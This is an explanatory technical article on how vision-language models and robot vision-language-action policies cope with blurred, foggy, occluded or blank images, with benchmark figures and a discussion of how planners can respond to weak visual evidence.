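Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words, and developers increasingly use them to describe traffic or choose a manoeuvre. Their scores on degraded images can look reassuring. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), most of the models answered driving questions about as accurately with corrupted images as with clean ones, while people became much less accurate.

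When the same study then replaced the images with black ones, GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, kept about 95% of its score. It could often guess a plausible answer from the question alone, because most traffic scenes are ordinary and the usual advice is to keep a safe distance. A stable score under corruption may therefore mean only that the model wasn't using much of the image.

This could also affect tests in which a vision-language model plans a path. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.39 metres on average, and the collision rate was 0.14%. Darkening the images left both figures almost unchanged, but another corruption raised them to 1.35 metres and 0.63%. The model may work well with dark images, or the darkened images may have kept enough contrast. A test with black images would show how well it can predict the path without any view of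 the road.

Newer models are not uniformly better. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, including one that Nvidia developed for driving, on four sets of driving questions. The effect of degraded images on accuracy and on the reliability of the models' confidence varied by model, dataset and kind of input. A method meant to strengthen the visual evidence helped only in some cases.

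### Robot policies that map images to actions

Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models under 22 kinds of disturbance, ten of them visual. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% in normal runs to an average of 40–63% with disturbances. Covering part of the image did the most harm, cutting success rates to a third of their normal level.

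Motion blur affected the policies very differently. The policy π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate with a blur 5 pixels wide, 36% at 9 pixels, and 0.5% at 15 pixels. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three widths. Part of TBD-VLA's loss may have a cause other than the blur, since the loss did not grow as the blur widened.

In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) degraded the images partway through each task, as might happen when a lens gets dirty. The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages also include two other kinds of blur.

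| Policy | Clean | Motion blur | Gaussian blur | Fog | Average of five | Average with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 71.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

Their adaptation method uses old information to bridge a gap, much as a tracker does. These policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so part of the old plan is always left unused. When the image suddenly degrades, that unused part still reflects the last clear view. In simulation, its distance from the plan a clean image would have produced was about half that of the new plan made from the degraded image. The method adjusts the policy towards the unused part and repeats this at each step. It recovered about a third of the loss in simulation, and on a real robot it raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61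 out of 1. It only works if the policy had a clear view to begin with.

The effect of degraded images also depends on the task. In one set of results in *StableVLA* (2026), the success rate on tasks that tested handling different objects was 96.0% with clean images and 98.6% in the heaviest fog. On long tasks with several steps, it fell from 93.2% to 17.8%. Longer tasks give a policy more chances to fail, and one mistake changes what the camera sees afterwards.

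### Which findings about detectors carry over

Like detectors, robot policies can fail suddenly as visual conditions worsen. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies at five levels of visual stress. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of attempts without stress and 68% at the middle level, but only 7% and 0% at the last two. The small drone detectors of Pouladi and colleagues similarly worked in thin fog but found nothing in thick fog. A policy or detector that passes a mild test may therefore be close to the point where it fails.

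Performance on clean images predicts robustness less reliably for robot policies than for detectors. In the tests by Michaelis and colleagues, detectors that were better on clean images were usually better on degraded ones. On clean images, OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of attempts and the related policy OFT in 67%, but at the fourth of the five degradation levels, OpenVLA succeeded in 7% and OFT in 32%. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best and worst policies on clean images were also the best and worst under disturbance, but the order of those in between changed. For example, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of normal runs and 50% of disturbed ones, while CogACT succeeded in 94% and 58%.

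Training on images with varied damage also seems to help end-to-end models, though the real-vehicle evidence comes from one car on one street. Engineers can compare a detector's boxes with the real objects to find out which pedestrians it missed, but they can't check an end-to-end model this way. When it drives too close to someone, they can't easily tell whether it failed to detect the person or chose a bad path.

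### What a planner can do when the images are poor

Even weak evidence of a person ahead can justify a response. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a person and 5 to braking hard, and braking would prevent the collision. Braking is then better if the probability of a person in the path is above 0.5%. If slowing down gently has a penalty of 0.5 and would also prevent the collision, it is worthwhile above 0.05%. A system that discards every box scoring below 0.5 never passes this evidence to the planner. The planner also needs probabilities, and a detector's scores are often poorly calibrated, so passing on all the weak boxes isn't enough.

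The planner's first response is usually to slow down. At 10 m/s, the car in the earlier example stops within about 13 metres, so it can cope with a very short detection range. But the planner needs an estimate of that range, and a degradation monitor's warning doesn't give the range in metres. The distance at which the system first detects other vehicles gives some indication, but only when there are other vehicles on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues drove at a fixed speed, so their tests don't show how many failures a slower car would have avoided.

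Wider margins protect against misplaced boxes but not against missed objects. A planner that leaves 0.5 metres around each object can hit one whose box is 0.6 metres off, and a margin that grows with uncertainty about the box's position would prevent that. But a car two metres wide has only 0.5 metres on each side in a three-metre gap, so a slightly larger margin would leave it stuck behind parked cars.

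Another view can help when an obstruction or glare affects only the current one. A car can edge forward past a parked van, a drone can change its angle to the sun, and a robot can use its second camera. Moving the camera is riskier with a policy that maps images directly to actions, since an unfamiliar camera position is one of the disturbances in Chen and colleagues' test. In fog, changing the angle helps little unless the camera also moves closer to the object.

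If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 24 m/s travels 120 metres before the handover is complete, twice the detection range in the fog example. The planner therefore has to request the handover while the images are still good enough to drive by, or slow down first. In the Tesla investigation, the late alerts didn't give drivers enough time to take over.

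A factory robot can usually stop at once, though production is lost. A car that stops in its lane on a foggy motorway becomes an obstacle that following drivers may see too late, so its planner has to slow it early enough to reach an exit or the hard shoulder. A drone may depend on its camera even to hover, and may need another sensor to land.
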